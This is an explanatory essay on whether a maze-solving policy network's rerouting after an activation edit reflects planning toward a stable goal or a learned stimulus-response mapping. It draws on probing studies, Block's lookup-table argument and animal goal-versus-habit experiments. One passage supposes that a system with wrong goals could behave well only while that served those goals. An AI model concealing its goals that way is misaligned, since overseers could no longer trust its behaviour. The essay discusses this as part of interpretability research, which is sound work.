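# Does rerouting after a world-state edit show a stable goal or a stimulus-response mapping?

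## What is edited in these experiments, and what are the two explanations?

In a standard interpretability experiment, researchers study a neural network that steers something, such as a character in a game or a figure on a grid. They find the part of the network's internal numbers that represents some fact about the surroundings, such as where a target is. They change that part while the network runs, leave the real surroundings as they were, and watch the path. The agent often heads for the place that the edited numbers indicate. In this report, rerouting means a change of path that fits the edited state and not the real one. Rerouting could mean that the agent has a fixed goal and a model of its world, but a much simpler system, such as a stimulus-response mapping, would reroute too, so the two are hard to tell apart.

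### A mouse in a maze

In an invented example, a simulated mouse runs through mazes of nine by nine squares. The walls differ from maze to maze, and the cheese can be on any open square. At each step, a neural network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left and right. The network is the mouse's policy, the function that turns what an agent observes into its next action.

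The mouse learned by reinforcement. According to Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the word comes from experimental psychology, where it refers to an event that makes a response more likely to recur in the same situation. For the mouse, that event is a reward for reaching the cheese. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the moves leading up to the reward more probable. After enough mazes, the mouse finds the cheese nearly every time.

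To turn the picture into four probabilities, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance, but a pattern of activations may correspond to a particular fact, such as "the cheese is at row 1, column 9". Such a pattern is called a feature. The features that represent the current state of the maze, including the positions of the cheese, walls and mouse, together make up the network's state representation.

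### Finding the feature and changing it

To look for the cheese feature, a researcher runs the mouse through a few thousand mazes. At each step she saves the activations of one middle layer, say 512 numbers, along with the square the cheese is on. She then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the square from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one list of 512 weights for each of the 81 squares. It multiplies the activations by each list, adds up the products, and picks the square with the highest total. If the probe does well on mazes it wasn't trained on, that layer contains information about where the cheese is. Each square's weights also give a direction, roughly the one in which the activations shift when the cheese is on that square.

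A good probe score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe is also trained and may compute part of the feature itself. Researchers therefore run the same probe on something that should not contain the feature already computed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, used the raw observation as input to its baseline probes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used an untrained copy of the network it studied.

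Their network, Othello-GPT, is the best-known case of this procedure. They trained it only to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, so its input never included the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least a fifth of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the same network layer in an untrained copy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe with an extra layer may have computed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) had already reduced this concern in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

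The probe result is even weaker evidence for the mouse, because the picture shows the cheese and a probe on the raw pixels might do nearly as well. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that even a perfect probe establishes only a correlation, since the information may be in the activations while the network's output depends on something else. The edit tests whether the output depends on that information.

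Suppose the real cheese is in the top right corner, at row 1, column 9, and the researcher wants the network to run as if it were in the bottom right. She stops the computation at the middle layer and adds a multiple of the probe's weights for the bottom-right square:

x′ = x + α·w

Here x is the 512 activations, w is the list of weights, and α sets the strength of the push. She may also subtract the weights for the top-right square. Then she lets the remaining layers run and repeats the operation at every step of the walk. The picture shows the cheese at the top right throughout.

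Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT by making this kind of addition at each layer. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had edited it less directly, adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They also found that after an edit to a single layer, later layers partly restore the original board from information the edit left unchanged, so they edited every layer from the middle of the network to the end.

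Researchers score these experiments by comparing what the agent does with what it should do in the edited state. This is simple in Othello because the rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues counted the moves the network wrongly included or omitted, and found an average of 0.12 errors per position after the edit. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 errors when predictions were compared with the altered board's legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it.

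In a maze, the routes to the real cheese and the edited one begin with the same move from many squares, so a correct move there does not show which cheese the mouse is heading for. Only the squares where the routes diverge are informative. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the closest real counterpart to the invented mouse. It scores a whole route by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the moves along it. A path of twenty moves at 0.9 each has a joint probability of only about 0.12, but its geometric mean is still 0.9, so a target does not score badly just because it is far away. Any such experiment also needs a control for the size of the edit, because a large enough edit in any direction may change an agent's path. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their edits with vectors from randomly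 initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

### Two things called a world model

The edited feature records where the cheese is. It does not record what happens when the mouse moves, which is what a transition model describes. For example, a move up from row 5, column 5 leads to row 4, column 5, unless there is a wall between them, in which case the mouse stays put. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model navigate mazes written as text. They use the standard notation, in which T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A network could in principle have an excellent policy without any part of it computing T.

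Researchers use "world model" both for a representation of the current state and for a model that predicts what happens next. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately choose the first, narrower meaning and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network meets their definition if it represents the current state, as a robot vacuum cleaner might by keeping a floor plan with its own position marked. They argue that a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored table of move sequences still has no model of the game. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses the term for a predictive model with enough information to simulate what the environment does next.

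The same split appears in the wider literature. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes it as understanding versus predicting, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers may report strong progress under one meaning of "world model" and remain incomparable under another. The edit to the mouse overwrote a state representation, so if the mouse reroutes, one may fairly say that it has a world model in the floor-plan sense. The edit gave no direct information about whether the mouse has one in the simulator sense, but because the term is ambiguous, readers could easily assume that it does.

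### Two explanations of the same walk

After the edit the mouse walks to the bottom right corner, where there is no cheese. Why?

On the goal explanation, the mouse is a planner, meaning that it chooses actions by comparing the consequences of possible routes. Its network takes the current state from the state representation, computes where each available move leads, continues along the routes that follow, and selects a move that begins a route to the cheese. A goal here is an outcome that explains an agent's choices even when circumstances change, because the agent picks actions that lead to it. On this explanation, the edit changed the square the computation aims for, so the path changed too. Bush and colleagues set out nearly the same requirements for planning: an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They do not require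 a separate module for the predictions, so an agent like the mouse could meet the requirements even though it is usually called "model-free". That label describes how engineers built and trained a network and leaves open what the network learned to compute.

The other explanation is that the mouse has a stimulus-response mapping, a learned link from a feature to an action that uses no information about where the action leads. In training, when the cheese feature indicated "below and to the right" and the square below was open, moving down tended to come before a reward, so training strengthened the link between that feature and moving down. When the researcher writes "below and to the right" into the activations, this link makes the mouse move down.

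Suppose the mouse is at row 5, column 5, with openings below and to the left, and the edited cheese is at row 9, column 9. A planner's network computes that, if the rest of the way is clear, moving down would leave the mouse 7 moves from the cheese and moving left would leave it 9 moves away, so it selects down. The stimulus-response mapping also selects down, but without computing distances.

The links in a stimulus-response mapping may respond to combinations of many features, including distant walls. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores one action for each situation. For a single fixed maze, the table would need at most 81 × 80 = 6,480 rows, one for each pair of mouse square and cheese square. If the walls changed with every maze, no table of practical size would work, and a reactive network would have to rely on links that carry over from one layout to another.

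A reasonable objection is that this contrast has less substance than it seems. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises two ways of describing a system from its behaviour, as a "device" defined by its input-output mapping or as an "agent" defined by what it optimises. The paper's borderline example is the thermostat, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" both describe it well and are about equally simple. Another example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Without any search through future moves, the network is entirely reactive, but it still plays at a high level, and "it wants to win" is by far the shortest useful description of it.

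A goal description can predict a reactive system's behavior well in the circumstances someone has observed. The system's internal workings still matter because the goal description and the stimulus-response description may predict different behavior in other circumstances. Plain edits put the network into a kind of situation that training covered, where the two descriptions agree.

### What "it has a stable goal" asserts

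The phrase bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them often gets counted as evidence for all.

One claim is that the network uses the feature. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe how this can fail. A layer may hold a representation in one part of its activations while the later computation uses only another part. A probe would find the representation, but editing it would change nothing. They say that if the model M, the simplified picture inside the network, has a causal role, its state should predict some aspect of the output, including after someone alters M. Plain edits test this claim most directly, and successful rerouting is good evidence for it.

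A further claim is that the network computes where its actions lead and uses that information to choose among them. The reactive mouse does not do this, even though it uses its cheese feature on every step. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) makes a related distinction by dividing a decision into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. An agent may have an accurate belief and still act badly because that mechanism does not use it.

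The stability claim is that one objective holds across circumstances. A mouse might plan competently towards the cheese in small mazes and towards the top right corner in large ones. It would compute consequences in both, but "it wants the cheese" would predict its behaviour poorly in large mazes. Mini and colleagues report a similar pattern in their network, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and in others to the region where the cheese lay during training. A thermostat, by contrast, holds one temperature through summer and winter but computes no consequences.

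The answer affects how well we can predict the mouse's behavior, especially in situations nobody has tested. Suppose a wall goes up between the mouse and a cheese two squares away, in an arrangement that never appeared in training. If the mouse plans with a working transition model and a stable goal, we can expect it to go around the wall. If it has a stimulus-response mapping, describing it as pursuing the cheese doesn't guarantee that it will. It may press against the wall, wander, or get around because one of its learned responses happens to suit the new arrangement.

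Mini and colleagues say they look inside networks because an agent in a new setting may stay competent while pursuing an aim its designers did not intend, and someone who knows that aim can better predict what the agent will do. Arghal and colleagues add that watching behaviour may not be enough, because a system with the wrong goals could behave well for as long as doing so served those goals. That worry applies far more to a planner than to a mapping, which may behave well in the tested cases but not outside its training.

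## Why does correct rerouting fit both explanations?

Correct rerouting fits both explanations because an edit changes only the facts that the rest of the network uses. If the edited facts describe a situation that training covered, a planner and a well-trained stimulus-response mapping will make the same move.

Let z stand for the features that the invented mouse's network computes from the picture: the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls. The later layers turn z into a move. Write P(z) for the move that a planner would choose and f(z) for the move that a stimulus-response mapping would produce. Suppose training has made the two agree:

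f(z) = P(z) for every z met in training

A researcher now overwrites z with z′, the features of another situation from training. The planner's move becomes P(z′) and the mapping's move becomes f(z′). Because training covered z′, these moves are the same, so the mapping reroutes just as the planner does.

We should expect any mapping that did well in training to reroute much as a planner would. Reward depends on the moves a network makes, not on how it computes them. If shorter routes earn more, a network earns the most by making the moves a planner would make, whether or not it plans. Training could still favour one kind of network, perhaps because small adjustments reach it more easily, but a plain edit doesn't test for that.

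The edit shows that the move depends on z, which rules out a network that learned one fixed route or gets its information about the cheese from somewhere else. But correct rerouting favours one explanation over the other only if it is more likely under that explanation. If a planner and a mapping would each make the correct move 95 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a researcher who gave the planner one chance in three beforehand should still give it one chance in three afterwards. More edits of the same kind won't change this, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

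In practice, edits often work only partly, and this also fits both explanations. Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer their maze network towards each open square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average route score was 0.647 when they edited one channel (a grid of activations laid out like the maze) and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels they thought tracked the cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so they concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. A planner that kept two records of the cheese's location would respond imperfectly to an edit of one of them, and so would a stimulus-response mapping with two such inputs.

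### A maze with one gap

The argument is easy to check by hand in a smaller maze with five rows and five columns, where row 1 is at the top. Column 4 is wall except for one open square, the gap. The mouse can start on any square in columns 1 to 3, and the cheese can be on any square in column 5. That gives 15 squares for the mouse, 5 for the cheese and 5 for the gap, or 15 × 5 × 5 = 375 starting situations. In this example, training covered them all.

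In the test, the mouse is at row 3, column 3, the cheese is at row 3, column 5, and the gap is in row 5. The shortest route goes two steps down, two to the right through the gap, and two up, which makes six. The researcher edits the gap feature from row 5 to row 1. In the edited maze the shortest route is again six steps: two up, two right, two down. So the mouse reroutes correctly if its first step switches from down to up. (Calling that "correct" already assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, which is a difficulty of its own.)

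A planner switches direction by calculating how many steps to the cheese would remain after each move. With the gap in row 5, five steps would remain after moving down and seven after moving up, so it goes down. With the gap in row 1, the counts are reversed, so it goes up.

A lookup table with 375 entries, one per starting situation, switches direction because the edit changes which entry the network uses. For this mouse square and this cheese square, the entry is "down" when the gap is in row 5 and "up" when it is in row 1. To finish the walk, the table needs another 125 entries, 25 for a mouse in the gap and 100 for a mouse in column 5 that is not yet at the cheese.

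A network could also have learned a short rule that doesn't use the distance to the cheese: go to the gap's row, cross, then go to the cheese's row. To follow it, the network first compares the gap's row with the mouse's row. The mouse is in row 3, so it moves down when the gap is in row 5 and up when the gap is in row 1 after the edit.

Like the planner, the rule takes a shortest route in all 375 situations. Suppose the mouse is at row r and column c, the gap is in row g and the cheese is in row t. Every route passes through the gap, so the mouse needs at least |r − g| + (4 − c) steps to reach the gap and at least 1 + |g − t| more to reach the cheese. The rule takes exactly that many. From columns 1 and 2 there can be several shortest routes, because the mouse can move right before or after it changes rows. If the planner always changes rows first in these cases, it makes the same moves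 as the rule in every situation. If a researcher moved the gap to each of the four other rows in every starting situation, all three networks would pass all 1,500 edits.

Watching the rest of the walk would not separate the three networks. The real wall is still closed at row 1, so after two steps up the mouse stands at row 1, column 3 and pushes against it. If the researcher keeps the edit in place, the planner still computes that right is the best move, the table still returns "right", and the rule still calls for a crossing. A successful edit to the gap is also no evidence that the mouse is heading for cheese. A mouse whose only aim was to stand in the gap would have taken the same two steps, and in this maze the cheese's row does not affect the best move until the mouse reaches column 5. To test whether the mouse is heading for cheese, the researcher would have to edit the cheese feature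 once the mouse was across, and all three networks would pass that test too.

### A planner is also a map from states to moves

One might object that the three networks are not really rivals. When the maze and the reward stay fixed, the best move depends only on the current state, so an optimal policy is a map from states to moves, however a network computes it. The planner is such a map, and recording its move in each of the 500 situations would produce the table.

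The objection is right within those 500 situations, where no test of behaviour could distinguish the planner from the table. The two explanations can still differ in what the mouse does when the maze changes, how much the network has to store, and what the network computes to choose a move.

Suppose the cheese is on the mouse's side of the wall, at row 3, column 1, with the mouse at row 3, column 3 and the gap in row 5. A planner with a working transition model goes two steps left. The table has no entry for this case. The rule takes the mouse down to the gap, through the wall and back up to row 3, where it stops in column 5, four columns from the cheese. The rule also doesn't specify which gap to use if the wall has two.

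Almost any network could store the table for a maze this small, because each row needs two bits to pick one of four moves, so 500 rows take 1,000 bits. The nine-by-nine mazes have 2⁸¹ possible layouts, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, because each of the 81 squares can be open or closed, although many of these layouts leave no route to the cheese.

The planner computes the numbers five and seven somewhere in its activations before it moves, while neither the table nor the rule ever computes them. A researcher could find this difference only by examining the layers that turn the edited feature into a move.

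### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that no behavioural test is enough to establish intelligence. He was arguing against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

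Block asks the reader to imagine the finite set of conversations that people could type in an hour. A very large team stores in a machine all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, and a team could build a similar machine for a test of any other fixed length. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

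He then extends the argument beyond conversation. If a creature's senses have limited resolution, only finitely many input sequences can reach it in a finite time, so a table could in principle cover them all and control a robot. The argument applies directly to a grid maze, which is already finite. For any finite list of edits, some table gives the correct reroute for every edit.

Block explains his verdict with a story about a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is really copying each one's moves against the other, so the skill is theirs. Likewise, if someone filled in the mouse's table by running a shortest-path program, the planning happened when they filled it in. Block adds that his machine would be no more intelligent if its recordings had come about by accident, because his objection is to how simple its processing is. Reinforcement learning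 falls between these cases, since it could fill in the table by trial and error without anyone having planned a route.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) argues that we cannot simply dismiss a lookup table as unintelligent. Suppose that researchers one day write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could in principle convert that program into a table that gives the same replies, much as compilers convert programs into faster forms. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

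He may be right about intelligence, but the question about the mouse is only whether its network uses information about where its moves lead. A table made from a planner's answers doesn't use that information. If the wall moved to column 3, the planner would compute new routes, but the table would still give the answers for a wall in column 4.

### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine. Block raises this objection himself and estimates that an hour-long test would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott limits the judge to 500-character messages, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and still counts roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn.

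Block replies that he needs only the logical possibility of such a machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Opponents might add that an intelligent system must also avoid this explosion in size. Block says that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion, because it concerns what happens inside the system.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and asks what a test could tell us about a machine that actually exists. His answer has two parts, one about sampling and one about storage. Suppose a judge draws k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine does well in three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all conversations, the probability of that result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for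 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

So a good sample shows that the machine can handle a large share of all possible conversations, including untried ones. The storage a machine needs to have answers ready for one particular conversation grows in proportion to the conversation's length, but the storage it needs for half of all possible conversations grows exponentially and soon exceeds what the universe could hold. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) later refined the estimate. A memorising machine that used the whole observable universe as storage could last about 37 seconds at a normal speaking rate. One with a radius of a mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could last less than six seconds.

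The same reasoning applies to a mouse trained on nine-by-nine mazes with arbitrary walls. Its network cannot hold a table with a row for each of the 10²⁴ layouts, and no training run could fill one in. So if the mouse finds the cheese in layouts drawn at random from the full set, it isn't using a table.

Limited training data can rule out a table even when there is enough storage for one. Suppose training covered only 300 of the 375 starting situations in the one-gap maze, and the mouse then made a correct first move in all of the other 75. A bare table has no rows for those 75. If it guessed at random, it would get them all right about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, even if two of the four moves were correct each time.

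Both replies depend on where the test situations come from. Shieber compares a test to a "cooked demo" if it only asks questions that the program's makers prepared it for. Such a test can look convincing to an onlooker, but it is no evidence of how the program would handle other questions. Plain edits have the same weakness. The sampling argument needs situations drawn from the whole range that its conclusion covers, but plain edits come only from the part that training covered.

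### What the reply leaves open

The argument from size rules out the table but not the short rule. The rule for the one-gap maze, "go to the gap's row", takes up almost no space, works on grids of any size, and would get all 75 untrained situations right. McDermott describes how a few devices like this can shrink a conversation table. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program with one storage slot for the name needs a single branch. The maze rule uses the same device to store the gap's row, and it replaces hundreds of table entries without computing consequences.

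For some tasks, a compact system does have to compute in a particular way. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) imagines someone in a room who adds twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so a book that fits in the room has to give a method for adding. The paper argues that even behaviour this simple is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities.

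The argument is persuasive for sums because any short method that always gives the right sum is a way of adding. A mouse only has to output a move, and it can get every move right without computing a distance or a route if its mazes have enough in common for a shortcut to work. So we can infer planning from "too small to be a table" only if the training mazes rule out such shortcuts, and the one-gap maze clearly allows them.

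Block had a different reason to doubt that a limit on size would be enough. He described a robot whose computer uses a theory of some person's psychology to work out what that person would do. Its storage need not grow explosively, because it applies the same theory at every step, yet Block suggested that it arguably would not be thinking. (Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far.) A case like this is less troubling for the mouse, because a network that simulated a planner step by step would work out the same distances and go around a new wall whenever the planner did.

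Collections of tricks are harder to classify. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations plus "a bag of tricks" might do as well in the Turing test as most people. McDermott objects that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", meaning that a program with enough good tricks is simply a capable program. A trained network could similarly combine dozens of short rules, each suited to one family of layouts, and its behavior would look more like a planner's as it gained rules.

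Some short procedures are hard to classify as planning or stimulus-response even when the network's workings are fully known. In a maze without loops, a network could repeatedly close any open square that has at most one open neighbour, unless the mouse or the cheese is on it. Eventually only the route to the cheese stays open, and the mouse follows it. This procedure never compares two routes, so it isn't a planner in the sense used here. But it isn't a stimulus-response mapping either, because it uses information about which squares connect, which is most of what a transition model contains. If someone closed one passage and opened another, leaving the maze without loops, the mouse would take the new route, even in a layout it had never met.

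## How do experiments on animals and people tell goals from habits?

A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever soon presses it often. If it presses because it expects the food and wants it, psychologists call the pressing goal-directed. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the press, they call it a habit, which is the animal version of a stimulus-response mapping. Both kinds of rat press while the lever keeps delivering the usual food, so psychologists can't tell them apart just by watching them press. They therefore change something the rat has learned about, such as how good the food is or which paths are open, and watch what it does before it can learn the new situation by trial and error.

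### Spoiling the food

The standard test is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the lever's food and the control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the method: the rat eats the food, an injection of lithium chloride makes it ill, and after several pairings it eats less of that food. When all the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats.

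Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite would have slowed both. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. The test also delivered no food. If pressing had still produced the spoiled food, a rat with a pure habit could have learned to stop because each press now had a nasty result. Without food, a rat can hold back only by combining two facts it learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad, and a link from the sight of the lever to the press contains neither.

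Whether a rat's lever press is goal-directed or habitual can depend on how long the rat has trained. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, rats with moderate training work less for a food once it is devalued, which indicates a goal-directed action, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it, which indicates a habit. Extensive training doesn't always produce habits, though. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points to many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

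### Making the press pointless

Contingency degradation changes what pressing achieves without changing the value of the food. Suppose the rat has a 5 per cent chance of a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance when it doesn't. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets with the same 5 per cent chance in seconds when the rat doesn't press. Food still follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer gains the rat anything.

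Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, pair this test with devaluation. Goal-directed actions respond to both changes, and habits respond to neither. If each pellet that follows a press strengthens a link from lever to press, the link should stay strong, because those pellets still arrive. But a rat that knows how many extra pellets pressing earns should press less.

The free pellets might also slow a rat by filling it up or keeping it at the food tray. A better design trains two levers with two foods and gives only one of the foods for free. A rat that is merely full should press both levers less, whereas a rat that knows which lever brings which food should slow mainly on the lever whose food is now free. Even this test is weaker than devaluation in one respect, because the rat experiences the new arrangement while it presses. It could gradually learn that pressing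 is no more rewarding than waiting, without knowing anything about the food itself.

### Learning without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran two maze experiments in 1930 that shaped this debate. They are closer to the case of the invented mouse than lever experiments are.

In Tolman and Honzik's latent learning experiment, three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none until day 11. According to the data summarised in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group ran as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the ten days without food but had no reason to use what they knew.

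The result is hard to explain if food is the only thing that strengthens a link between a junction and a turn. On that account, the late group would have started learning on day 11, ten days behind the rats fed from the start. However, the rats without food also improved somewhat over the first ten days, so they may have found something else rewarding, such as getting out of the maze. That could explain some early learning, but it doesn't easily explain such a sudden improvement after a single meal.

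### Closing a path

The detour experiment tested whether rats know how paths connect. Three paths led from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 shared a final stretch. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* repeats the experiment's schedule with simulated animals. On day 1 they make 12 runs with all paths open and mostly take path 1. Over the next 13 days they make 156 runs with path 1 blocked at a point that leaves path 2 open. On day 15 the block moves to the shared stretch, closing both paths.

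When Tolman and Honzik moved the block in this way, most rats turned back and took path 3. A rat that had learned only to prefer path 1, then path 2, then path 3 should have tried path 2, as it had done for almost two weeks whenever it found path 1 closed. To skip path 2, the rat has to use the fact that the moved block closes path 2 as well. The experiment therefore rules out a fixed ranking of paths as the explanation, which devaluation and latent learning experiments do not.

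*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which rats needed several exposures to a set of paths before they switched to the best shortcut, or failed to choose it among new paths. People in walled mazes can be poor at judging the direction from one place to another, which also makes shortcuts hard to find.

### Learners between habit and planning

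A learner can store something richer than a stimulus-response link and still not plan. The simplest example uses cached action values. For each state and each action, the learner keeps one number, the total reward it expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less. After every step it adjusts the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward that just arrived, and s′ is the state the learner has reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far Q(s, a) moves, and the discount γ, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. The learner picks the action with the highest stored value, which it can do without any record of where the actions lead. Researchers in this field call such learning "model-free" and planning "model-based". Unlike engineers, they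 use these labels for what the learner computes.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores more. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition:

M(s, s′) = expected total of γᵗ over all future times t at which the learner is in s′, starting from s

M(s, s′) is therefore a discounted count of visits to s′, assuming that the learner keeps behaving as it has been. It keeps the reward R(s′) of each state separately and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

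V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) · R(s′)

*Reward Bases* derives the counts from T, the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the learner's current policy. The formula is M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, so M sums the discounted probabilities of being in each state now, one step later, two steps later and so on. A learner that has stored M can compute new values immediately after any change to the rewards, but it cannot recover the individual steps from M while it is choosing.

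### An example with two boxes

Suppose a rat stands at a junction. Going left takes it into a left-hand room and then to box A, where there is food worth 10. Going right takes it into a right-hand room and then to box B, where there is food worth 4. Set γ to 0.9 and start counting when the rat enters a room. For the move left, the successor representation stores 1 visit to the left-hand room, 0.9 visits to box A and none to box B. For the move right, it stores 1 visit to the right-hand room, 0.9 to box B and none to box A. The rooms have no food, so the values are:

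left: 0.9 × 10 = 9

right: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

The cached values are also 9 and 3.6, and a planner gets the same totals by following each route. All three learners go left.

Now the experimenter swaps the foods and puts the rat directly into each box, so it learns about the swap without walking from the junction. A rat using the successor representation keeps its visit counts and updates the rewards. Left is now worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it goes right on its next run, as does the planner. The learner with cached values goes left, because it has made no move that would change its old values of 9 for left and 3.6 for right.

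Next, the experimenter puts the foods back, closes the passage from the left-hand room to box A, and places the rat in that room, where it sees that the passage is closed. The planner combines "left leads to the left-hand room" with "that room no longer leads to box A", values left at 0, and goes right for 3.6. The successor representation has corrected its counts for the left-hand room, but its counts for going left at the junction still include 0.9 visits to box A. It therefore still values left at 9, and a rat using it walks into the dead end.

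The rat recovers by making more runs. If each failed run moves the count halfway to its new value of 0, the first failed run lowers the count from 0.9 to 0.45. Left is then worth 4.5, still more than the 3.6 for right. The second lowers the count to 0.225 and the value of left to 2.25, so the rat goes right.

The successor representation adapts at once when a reward moves to a place the rat's old behaviour already led to, but not otherwise. Suppose the right-hand room also leads to a box C, which was always empty, so the rat stopped going there and its count for C fell to 0. If food worth 30 appears in box C, a planner values going right at 0.9 × 30 = 27. The successor representation still reflects the rat's old behaviour of going to box B, so it multiplies 30 by 0 and the value of going right stays at 3.6.

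The successor representation handles devaluation and latent learning without planning, because both involve a change in how good a known place or food is. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. The two tests are therefore good evidence against cached values and stimulus-response links, but they don't show whether the animal can work out a route step by step, which the detour test does provide evidence about.

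### Testing people on rewards and paths

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested how people respond to changes in rewards and transitions. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. The researchers then showed only the middle and final images, with the rewards swapped in some games and the links between middle and final images swapped in others. Both changes reversed which starting image was better, but nobody saw a starting image again until the researchers asked which one they preferred.

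*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that psychologists had traditionally read success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of planning. A planner should adapt equally well to both changes, a learner using cached values should adapt to neither, and a learner using the successor representation should adapt only to the reward change. People changed their preferences more after the reward change than after the transition change (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but they still changed them far more after the transition change than in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05). They also answered more slowly after the transition change, as we would expect if they had to work something out.

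People might be planners who learn about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. Momennejad and colleagues tested this possibility in a further experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle. They added a condition like box C above, where a large new reward appeared in a place that the person's earlier choices had not led to. Adapting to this change requires learning about a reward, so a planner that learns transitions slowly should do it easily, but the successor representation should fail.

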